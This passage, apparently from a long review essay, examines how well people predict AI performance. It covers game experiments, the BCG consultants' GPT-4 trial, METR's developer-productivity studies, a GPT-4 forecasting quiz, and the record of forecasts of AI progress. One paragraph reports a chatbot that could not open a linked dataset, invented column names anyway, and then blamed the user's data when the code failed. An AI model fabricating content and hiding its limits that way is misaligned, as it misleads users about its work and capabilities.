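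On four of the decisions, at least 75 percent of the people who received no explanations guessed correctly. On several others, people did no better than the 25 percent expected by chance, with or without explanations. In one of these, the program attacked an enemy fort, and 77 percent guessed wrong, many because they expected it to attack an enemy tank elsewhere that was weak or was threatening a friend. In two others, it chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of a similar group.

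The same program made all the decisions, so its strength and general style were constant, but only some of its choices fitted people's intuitions. A large fixed gap in strength can't explain why people predicted one choice easily and did worse than chance on another. Capability could still explain the difference if the surprising choices were the cleverest ones, but Anderson and colleagues didn't measure how good each choice was.

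The program's reasoning did have a flaw. During training it had sometimes attacked friends at random, and its predictions still included losing points that way even though it had stopped exploring at random. Only eight participants noticed, all of whom had seen charts of the points the program predicted for each action. An observer who assumed these predictions were correct would have misunderstood the program because of this flaw, not because of its skill.

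Participants showed no sign of learning over the 14 decisions. The grandmasters learned from a similar number of examples, but they were experts who studied full continuations, and Schut and colleagues had grouped the examples around a few ideas. In the strategy game, people who received two kinds of explanation described the program better afterward than those who received none. But they made the worst predictions of any group on three decisions, and some complained of having too much information to consider.

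### A strong engine that plays like a person

None of these experiments had people predict two equally strong programs, one trained to play like people and one not. No published study of chess, Go or a similar game appears to have done this.

Suitable programs may already exist. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a method for building them, which looks ahead for good moves but penalizes those that people would be unlikely to play:

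value of a strategy = expected result − penalty × distance from human play

The program plays to win when there is no penalty and imitates people when the penalty is very large. In chess, Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy, intermediate penalties produced programs that were more human-like and closer to expert strength than pure imitation did. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces Allie, an engine that chose the same move as a human player in 55.7 percent of positions, compared with 51.6 percent for Maia. Adding a search of future positions, which normally makes an engine stronger, left Allie's figure almost unchanged at 55.9 percent.

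These figures measure how well the engines predict people. If people predict an engine by imagining their own move, they should also find the more human-like engine easier to predict. But experienced players may have learned how ordinary engines play, and could find a strong engine with human habits more confusing at first.

A direct test should include positions with several equally good moves. If people mispredict the less human-like engine even there, the reason can't be that it found a better move than they did. In positions with only one good move, two engines strong enough to find it will both play it, and both will surprise a weaker player.

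## Consultants and programmers judging AI in their own work

The grandmasters who learned to find more of AlphaZero's moves knew chess thoroughly and had studied the program's choices. Most professionals know their own field just as well but have never studied an AI system that way. Three kinds of expertise could still help them predict which tasks an AI will handle: skill in the task, experience with AI tools, and knowledge of how AI models are built. On a tax question, a tax lawyer may have only the first kind and a machine learning engineer only the other two.

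Neither skill at the landing game nor frequent use of AI improved people's predictions in the earlier results, which gives little reason for optimism. Professionals who use AI for work they know well are a fairer test of whether skill and experience help.

### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7 percent of the firm's consultants below management level. The results first circulated in 2023 and appeared in a journal in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned a third of the consultants to work without AI, a third to use GPT-4, and a third to use GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on writing good prompts.

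About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ideas, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had checked in advance that GPT-4 could give useful answers to simple requests for this kind of work.

The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion. GPT-4 tended to get the answer wrong even when it received both documents.

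| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand task: correct recommendations | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand task: coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

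GPT-4 made the consultants faster and better at the shoe tasks, and the weaker half gained more. On the brand task, consultants in the two groups that used GPT-4 were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it.

Training slightly improved the consultants' work on the shoe tasks but may have made their brand recommendations worse. The untrained consultants' recommendations were correct 71 percent of the time and the trained consultants' 60 percent, but this difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it could be chance. The trained consultants also spent about five minutes less on the brand task, and that difference is clearly significant. Learning to write better requests may have made them trust the answers more without helping them notice a wrong one.

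Nobody asked the consultants to predict whether GPT-4 would get the brand right, so the experiment shows misprediction only indirectly. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the loss to people misjudging whether a task lies outside an AI's competence. The consultants may instead have had no firm expectation and found GPT-4's argument convincing. Graders who didn't know the correct answer found recommendations written with AI more coherent, even among those that named the wrong brand. If the argument did convince the consultants, they failed at checking an answer rather than at predicting one.

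If GPT-4 always named the wrong brand, and consultants who ignored its choice did as well as those without AI, then roughly 14 percent of the untrained group and 24 percent of the trained group adopted its answer when they would otherwise have been right. Most consultants who could solve the problem alone apparently still solved it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also designed the brand task so that people would do well and GPT-4 would struggle, and they adjusted it over several rounds of testing. The loss therefore shows what can happen on such a task, but not how often consultants meet one. They used only one such task, and another might have produced a larger loss or a much smaller one.

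Dissimilarity fits this result better than capability does. GPT-4 can't have been too capable for the consultants to follow, since 84 percent of those without AI solved the problem. A junior colleague who wrote such a polished recommendation would probably have understood the interviews, but GPT-4 could write one without drawing the right conclusion from them.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that people rely too much on AI when it does very well on neighboring tasks. Their experiment doesn't test this, because each consultant did either the 18 shoe tasks or the brand task, so nobody saw GPT-4 succeed at the shoe tasks before it failed on the brand task. Any excessive trust came from something else, such as earlier use of ChatGPT or the quality of GPT-4's writing.

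The experiment also provides little evidence on whether experience with AI would have protected them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted their estimates for seven measures of exposure to AI, including how often people used ChatGPT and how well they understood language models, and the loss stayed almost the same. But random assignment had already made the groups similar on these measures, so the adjustment was unlikely to change the estimates much. Comparing the loss among daily ChatGPT users with the loss among people who had never used it would be more informative.

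### Developers who thought AI made them faster

The research organization METR did record predictions in its trial of software developers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random, with equal odds, whether they could use AI for it.

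When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were also free to leave the AI alone. Becker and colleagues measured its effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The researchers also asked 88 outside experts to forecast the result and paid them more for more accurate forecasts. After the trial, the developers estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

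| Who estimated the effect | People | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 16 | −24% |
| Developers, after the trial | 16 | −20% |
| Machine learning experts | 54 | −38% |
| Economics experts | 34 | −39% |
| Measured result | | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it and later believed they had needed 80, but they needed about 119. The measurement is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent more time, but even the lower end is far from every group's estimate.

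The developers' forecasts tracked the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. That mostly shows that they knew which jobs were big. A developer who took 24 percent off every estimate would get the same correlation without knowing anything about which tasks suit AI.

A better reason to think they misjudged individual tasks is that they could always choose to work without AI. If they had wanted only to save time and had known when AI would help, being allowed to use it couldn't have slowed them down on average. Some may have accepted a delay because working with AI felt easier, and several reported that taking part in the trial led them to use AI too much. But they believed they had saved 20 percent of their time, which suggests that most hadn't knowingly accepted a delay.

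The trial also shows why using a tool may not correct a mistaken belief about it. A developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing requests, waiting and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. A developer can easily notice the typing he saved and overlook the time he spent on suggestions he rejected.

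Skill in the task seems to have made AI less useful. The slowdown was larger on tasks developers already knew well, though Becker and colleagues call the evidence for this moderate. Developers said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, such as why an odd line of code had to stay to support older versions. They could describe this weakness, yet on average they still expected AI to save them a quarter of their time.

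Knowing how models are built didn't help either. The machine learning experts' forecast was one point closer to the truth than the economists' and 14 points further from it than the developers'. The developers may have done better because they knew their own projects, but all three groups got the direction wrong. The outside experts forecast only an average effect, so their estimates don't show whether they could have identified the tasks where AI helps.

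As with the brand task, superior AI capability can't explain the error, because these developers were better at the work than the AI. The AI's uneven abilities may have contributed. In preliminary tests, autonomous agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote code that did the main job but left out documentation, important tests or the required formatting. A human programmer who can solve the hard part of a task can normally do these things too, so anyone who judged the AI by the hard part would underestimate how much work remained.

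The error was also partly about people, because the time a task takes with AI depends on how developers write requests, how carefully they check the results and when they give up. Someone could know which code a model would get right and still misjudge how long a developer would take to find that out. In the efficiency-gain illusion, people likewise underestimated how long simple tasks would take them with AI.

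### Later tools and withheld tasks

The slowdown applies to tools from early 2025. In August 2025, METR (2026) started a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. This time, AI appeared to speed up the work. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with it (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new developers took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

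METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of the developers who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Those who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a single task had taken.

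The 18 percent saving is close to the 24 percent that the original group had forecast for the older tools. That forecast was badly wrong in spring 2025 and roughly right some months later because the tools had changed, not because the group had become better at predicting AI.

A developer who holds back a task is predicting how AI would perform on it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. If such judgments were right, these developers could tell fairly well which tasks AI handles, but the experiment missed the evidence because they withheld those tasks. But METR warns that developers' reports of large time savings can be quite unreliable, as the first trial showed.

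*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked separately at the submitted tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. AI reduced the time for these by an estimated 12 percent, compared with 6 percent for all submitted tasks. The forecasts therefore seem somewhat informative about where AI helps, although 12 percent is modest for tasks on which developers expected a substantial saving. The tasks that developers held back might have shown a bigger difference.

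### A quiz about GPT-4

Both field experiments measured how people work with AI. A more direct test is to ask people whether a model will answer a given question correctly. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, did this in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), an online quiz of 28 questions, including naming the capital of France, finding the best move in tic-tac-toe and writing code. He suspected that most people who speak confidently about the limits of language models don't know what current models can do.

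Players enter the probability that GPT-4 answered each question correctly. The quiz scores them by log-loss:

log-loss = −ln(probability that the player gave to what actually happened)

Lower scores are better. A player who enters 50 percent every time scores 0.69. On a single question, a player scores 0.11 for giving the actual result a 90 percent chance and 6.9 for giving it a one-in-a-thousand chance.

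The average player did worse than someone answering 50 percent every time on 26 of the 28 questions. The exceptions were questions about the capital of France and a problem in integral calculus. The average loss over all the questions was 1.40, about twice the loss from leaving every answer at the default setting. One of the worst results, a loss of 2.22, was on a question about the best move in tic-tac-toe, although most people find that game easy and integration hard.

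These scores look terrible, but they don't show that players had no idea what GPT-4 could do. Log-loss punishes overconfidence very heavily, as three imaginary players show:

| Player | Average log-loss |
|---|---|
| Always enters 50% | 0.69 |
| Right on 80% of questions, always 80% sure | 0.50 |
| Right on 80% of questions, always 99.9% sure | 1.38 |

The last two players are equally good at telling which questions GPT-4 can answer, but the overconfident one scores about as badly as the real average. The real players could therefore have been fairly good at telling the questions apart but far too confident. Their average loss doesn't distinguish overconfidence from poor ability to tell the questions apart. An AUC for each player would measure how well they ranked the questions, regardless of confidence.

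The quiz also can't show whether experts do better, because Carlini published average losses for all players together, not by background. Anyone could play, but people who seek out such a quiz probably know more about AI than most. The questions may also be unusually hard, since Carlini invites readers to send in ones that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses. The quiz is about GPT-4 as it was at its launch in 2023, so the right answers for a current model would be quite different.

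A related test did use people who study language models for a living. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asked them which of two research ideas would work better in experiments. Five researchers in each of five areas, such as reasoning and AI agents, judged pairs from their own area. The majority vote within each area was right for 48.9 percent of the 45 pairs overall, about the same as tossing a coin. Taking only the best researcher in each area raised this to 60 percent, but the best were identified by their results on the same pairs, which inflates the figure.

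With only 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be well above or below one-half. The task also differs from predicting whether a finished model will answer a given question. A researcher who can't foresee which new training method will work might still have a good sense of what existing models can do. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that people who understand how models are built can foresee how they will behave.

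### What programmers assume about a chatbot

Some mispredictions happen simply because people don't know what a chatbot is connected to. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes in people's conversations with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and could only read and write text. It couldn't access the web, run programs or remember earlier conversations.

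O'Brien and colleagues used language models to search 11,429 English conversations about the programming language Python for signs of eight misconceptions, and then checked the candidates by hand. They found at least one misconception in 450 of the conversations. In 221, the user expected the chatbot to open a link or otherwise use the internet. In 85, the user treated it as a calculator, in 84 the user asked it to run code, and in 62 the user wanted a picture, sound or other output that it couldn't produce.

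That is about 4 percent of the conversations, and probably an undercount. The search may have missed cases, and many false beliefs never show up in what people type. But some users may have known a request was impossible and made it anyway to see what would happen.

Expecting a chatbot to open a link is a natural projection from humans, since any colleague with a computer could do it, but it could also come from using a different product. OpenAI let GPT-4 run Python in 2023, at first only as an option for paying subscribers, so a user who expected a chatbot to run code could be right in one chat window and wrong in another. In both cases, the user did not misjudge how capable the model itself was.

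The chatbot often did little to correct the mistake. It explicitly said what it was unable to do, with phrases such as "I cannot", in only about a quarter of the conversations with a misconception about internet access. In one of the conversations, a user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyze it. The chatbot couldn't open the file and made up the names of some columns. When the program failed, it told the user to check that the dataset contained those columns. A user could have many such conversations and see programs fail without learning that the chatbot couldn't open the files.

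The chats were anonymous, so they don't show whether experienced programmers made these mistakes less often. Many current assistants can browse the web and run code, so most of these requests would now be reasonable. But the product and its settings still determine what an assistant can access, and users can't work those out from programming knowledge alone.

### Which expertise helps

Skill in a task helps people catch errors, but there is no good evidence that it helps people foresee them. On the brand task, consultants who had solved a similar problem without AI were about 11 percentage points more likely to be right. This average includes those who worked without AI throughout, so the difference may only mean that the consultants who had solved the similar problem were better analysts. The developers had more skill in their tasks than almost anyone and still got the effect of AI backward.

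The evidence on experience with AI tools is mixed. In METR's first trial, developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. But O'Brien and colleagues cite a laboratory study of the coding assistant Copilot in which first-time users over-relied on it more often than experienced users did. People may learn to check an AI's work before they learn to predict which work will be wrong. The late-2025 forecasts that TFD analyzed are better evidence that working with AI tools gives people some sense of where the tools help, but without beginners for comparison, the forecasts can't establish that experience was the reason.

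Knowledge of how models are built has the weakest record of the three. Machine learning experts did no better than economists, and language researchers did no better than chance. But neither group had to predict which tasks a particular model would pass, so their knowledge might still help with that.

None of these kinds of expertise clearly improved prediction, and a lack of feedback is a likely reason. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's move after choosing their own, but the developers never saw the same task done both with and without AI. METR could test this by having two equally experienced developers do each task, one with AI and one without, and showing both how long each took. If their forecasts for later tasks improved, the earlier errors would have come from a lack of feedback, not from something about AI that experts can't learn.

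## Forecasters of AI progress

METR's developers came close to predicting later AI tools, though they weren't trying to. Other people make trend forecasts, such as what score the best model will reach on a mathematics test by the end of next year.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts of AI progress, including his own, with what happened. Almost everyone had expected slower progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments about world events) underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months.

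### Forecasts and outcomes

Many of these forecasts come from a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

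| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Experts | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Public | 50% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Experts | 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey |
| METR time horizon | Experts | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
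| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, more than Todd had forecast for the end of 2026. He expected 97 percent by 2030, and models came close to that score more than three years early.

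LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert did not expect a score of 33 percent until the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached it shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. The test had only 15 problems at the time, as a reader pointed out, and a few lucky solutions on such a small test can make a forecast look very wrong. GPT-5.2 had solved five problems, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Todd reports a score of 53 percent by the end of 2025, which would be eight of 15.

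The METR time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the institute's survey opened on April 20, 2026. On May 8, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the panel's year-end forecasts were nearly out of date three days before the survey closed.

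The pattern is older than these models. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, describes forecasts that he had commissioned in 2021 for MATH, a set of mathematical problems, and reports that progress was much faster than predicted. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, who gave these probabilities to what later happened:

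| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that superforecasters and experts both expected too much of climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

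Longer-range forecasts have also moved a long way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

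Scoring can fail to show even a miss that large. A solution counts under the expert panel's question about these problems only once the Clay Institute has accepted it, which takes at least two years from publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave AI a 2 percent chance by 2027 mainly because of this rule. His forecast will probably score well, though it gives little information about how fast he expected AI to improve.

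### People who expected too much

Some groups did not underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through the AI Digest, a website and newsletter. Around the start of 2025, their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Todd's forecast was lower, even though he made it in or after August 2025 and for a date one year later than theirs. The respondents followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

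The LessWrong post *2025 in AI predictions* finds that a sample of notable predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated progress. For example, one person predicted a top score of 75 percent on the test Humanity's Last Exam, but the best score was about 37 percent. The review's caveat is that people who make bold near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid takeoff published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, then raised the figure to about 75 percent in July. Todd estimates 70 to 90 percent. Progress was still faster than nearly everyone except the boldest forecasters expected.

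### Errors about pace

In the school mathematics experiment, people expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones, and the two errors nearly canceled out. Forecasters of AI progress instead misjudge how soon AI systems will reach a given score, and forecasters in the same group mostly err in the same direction. Their errors resemble that of the observer in the ten-task example who had an outdated idea of system D's level.

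Several low forecasts can also come from a single mistake. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or return to the older, slower trend. He often chose a number halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so most of his forecasts were too low for the same reason, and they are not independent evidence that people misjudge AI.

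Todd's other mistake was not fully appreciating that low benchmark scores tend to keep doubling rather than rise by a fixed number of points. Suppose a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in six months. After another 18 months, it will be 10 percent if it keeps gaining two points every six months, but 32 percent if it keeps doubling.

He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. In a yearly review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a FrontierMath score of about 80 percent by the end of 2026. That was still too low, but much closer than the forecasts from 2025.

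This evidence doesn't support the capability explanation. Forecasters can extend a trend in scores without following a model's reasoning, and they underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark even in 2021, when models could solve few of its problems. They misjudged how fast the systems were changing, and better data on recent scores seem to have improved their forecasts.

### Did forecasters miss by more on tasks that people find hard?

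Cognitive dissimilarity could still contribute to forecasting errors. A forecaster who assumes that AI finds the same tasks hard as people do would expect it to master easy tasks first and olympiad problems last, and would underestimate progress most on the tasks people find hardest. Nobody appears to have tested this across a large set of forecasts.

Epoch AI's survey allows a rough check, because its benchmarks range from simple office work to advanced mathematics. Percentage points are a poor measure of the misses, since a gain from 90 to 95 percent halves the number of failures and a gain from 50 to 55 percent hardly changes it. The odds of success work better:

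miss = odds implied by the outcome / odds implied by the forecast

The odds are the share of tasks passed divided by the share failed. A miss of 1 means a perfect forecast, and a higher number means people underestimated progress.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Forecast | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in software | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
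| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The forecasters underestimated progress on simple computer tasks and were almost exactly right about advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), the reverse of what projection predicts. But their largest error was on Cybench, which is also very hard for people. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern either way. The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast also depended heavily on when people made their predictions. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24 percent, up from the previous record of 2 percent. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 percent too low, and later ones were about 10 percent too high.

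The results of the 2022 tournament fit projection better. Both groups were most surprised by the olympiad gold medal and least surprised by the result on QuALITY, a reading test that careful readers do well on. But the probability of an outcome also depends on the starting score and the time allowed, and these differed between the questions.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in expert biology. OpenAI raised its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, which the median respondent in Epoch AI's survey had given a 30 percent chance. Many had doubted that models could give beginners meaningful help. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated such help. Without forecasts for comparable work that people find easy, it is unclear whether forecasters underestimated the models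 because the work is hard for people.

Researchers build most new benchmarks to be hard for both people and models, so most known forecasting misses are on hard tasks, whatever caused them. A fair comparison would require the same people to forecast pairs of benchmarks, one easy for people and one hard, with the same current model score and recent growth.

### What forecasters said they were thinking

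Forecasters' written reasons are more informative than the size of their errors. Some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend in Cybench scores, saying that the tasks looked hard. Others thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. The first group may have been assuming that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, but the second group's reason doesn't involve that assumption.

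Forecasters who predicted low scores on OSWorld thought that a model would need to interpret images of the screen, which language models did badly. Epoch AI points out that a model can do much of the work without using those images. The forecasters seem to have assumed that a model would have to work the way a person does, which led them to underestimate AI on a task that people find easy. This is one of the clearer signs of cognitive dissimilarity in the forecasting record.

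Projection can also make a forecast too high. Epoch AI's reviewer thought a score of 75 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so the reviewer reasoned that models able to solve most graduate-level problems should score close to 75 percent. But the levels didn't separate the problems models could solve from those they couldn't, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument.

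Mayland tried to correct for this bias. He said a problem that seemed extremely hard to him might be easy for AI, citing Moravec's observation that machines can reason well but perceive badly. He gave AI a 40 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, about twice the median forecast of either the experts or the superforecasters. But he said the biggest influence on his forecast was a public statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be close to solving one.

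Expecting AI to be unlike people can mislead too. In 2023, Jessica Taylor predicted that language models might learn to write a 20-word sequence with certain repetitions but would probably still fail at a similar task that is easy for humans. She later judged that she had underestimated the models.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 follow human difficulty within each area but not across areas. For example, she expected AI to manage planning a child's birthday party but not a wedding with 100 guests, which is harder for people. Yet she expected AI to solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad before it could organize that wedding. She also thought that AI would probably not write a publishable paper for a top mathematics journal by the end of the year. That forecast looks too cautious, since Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October.

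### From benchmark scores to practical results

A person who does very well in law exams can usually do at least some legal work. If forecasters assume the same about AI, they will probably overestimate how useful a system with a given benchmark score is in practice. In the best-documented errors, however, forecasters expected too little of AI.

Respondents to Epoch AI's survey were fairly accurate about benchmarks, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath but expected revenue of only about $17 billion. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, but it put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

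Revenue forecasts for 2025 were too low partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was outdated. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even if forecasters had known this and expected revenue to triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

Revenue is a crude measure of practical results, because customers may pay for a tool that helps only a little. The share of work done with AI's help is a more direct measure. According to Todd, most forecasters expected this share to be 4 percent by the end of 2025, and it was actually 5.7 percent. They also expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and he finds none. Someone quoted in the LessWrong review expected an improved version of the AI agent Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months, which didn't happen. That person may have assumed that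 an AI with the ability to do a job would be employed to do it, as one might assume of a human applicant, but one bold claim is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

Many forecasters evidently expect the use of AI to lag behind its abilities. Mayland compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He predicted that self-driving cars would provide 2.2 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert predicted 7.3 percent. His reasons were regulation and the time it takes to expand from city to city, which would slow down any new technology, so they don't show that he expected AI's mix of skills to differ from a person's.

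A direct test would ask some forecasters to suppose that a model reaches a certain score and estimate how much of the related job it could do. Others would answer the same question about a person with that score. No such study seems to exist.

### Experts and generalists

Superforecasters are generalists whose strength is their method. Mayland first checks what a question means and how often similar things have happened. He then looks for a comparable trend, imagines how he might be wrong, and decides how far to trust the people making claims. This method helped him find the Clay Institute's two-year rule. However, past frequencies are a poor guide when the cause is new. He noted that the Millennium Prize problems were about 100 years old on average and that only one had been solved, but that record comes from mathematicians working without capable AI.

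In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the actual AI results an average probability of 24.6 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for superforecasters. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups also failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends, though many questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen.

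The experts' advantage over superforecasters on AI may reflect optimism about the technology they work on rather than better insight. On the climate technology questions, experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate.

Technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the advantage either. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

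Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for experts. They now expect a model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, while experts say 2030 and the public says 2037.

Forecasters have also had to judge AI's progress at forecasting itself. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He had doubted that such models were the right tool. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test. De Neufville still thinks he was probably right about the models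 of 2025, but he hadn't expected AI to catch up so soon. Superforecasters' earlier expectations are disputed. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to calling them "bullish" about when AI would win, and argues that the full survey report gives a very different picture from the institute's summary.

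## Predicting AI from measured task demands instead of intuition

Forecasters of AI progress did better once they had good data on recent scores. Measurement might also help people predict whether a model will pass a particular task. If a statistical program can learn from a model's record which new tasks it will pass, then the model's failures are not random, and people who can't foresee them are missing a pattern that the program found. If no program can do this, the failures may be inherently unpredictable, in which case people don't mispredict them because they misunderstand the model.

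### Rating questions on 18 scales

The most developed method of this kind is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. They wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand a question can make. Eleven are mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five are areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes to complete. A 19th score measures how hard the answer is to guess, so a question with four options gets 75 out of 100.

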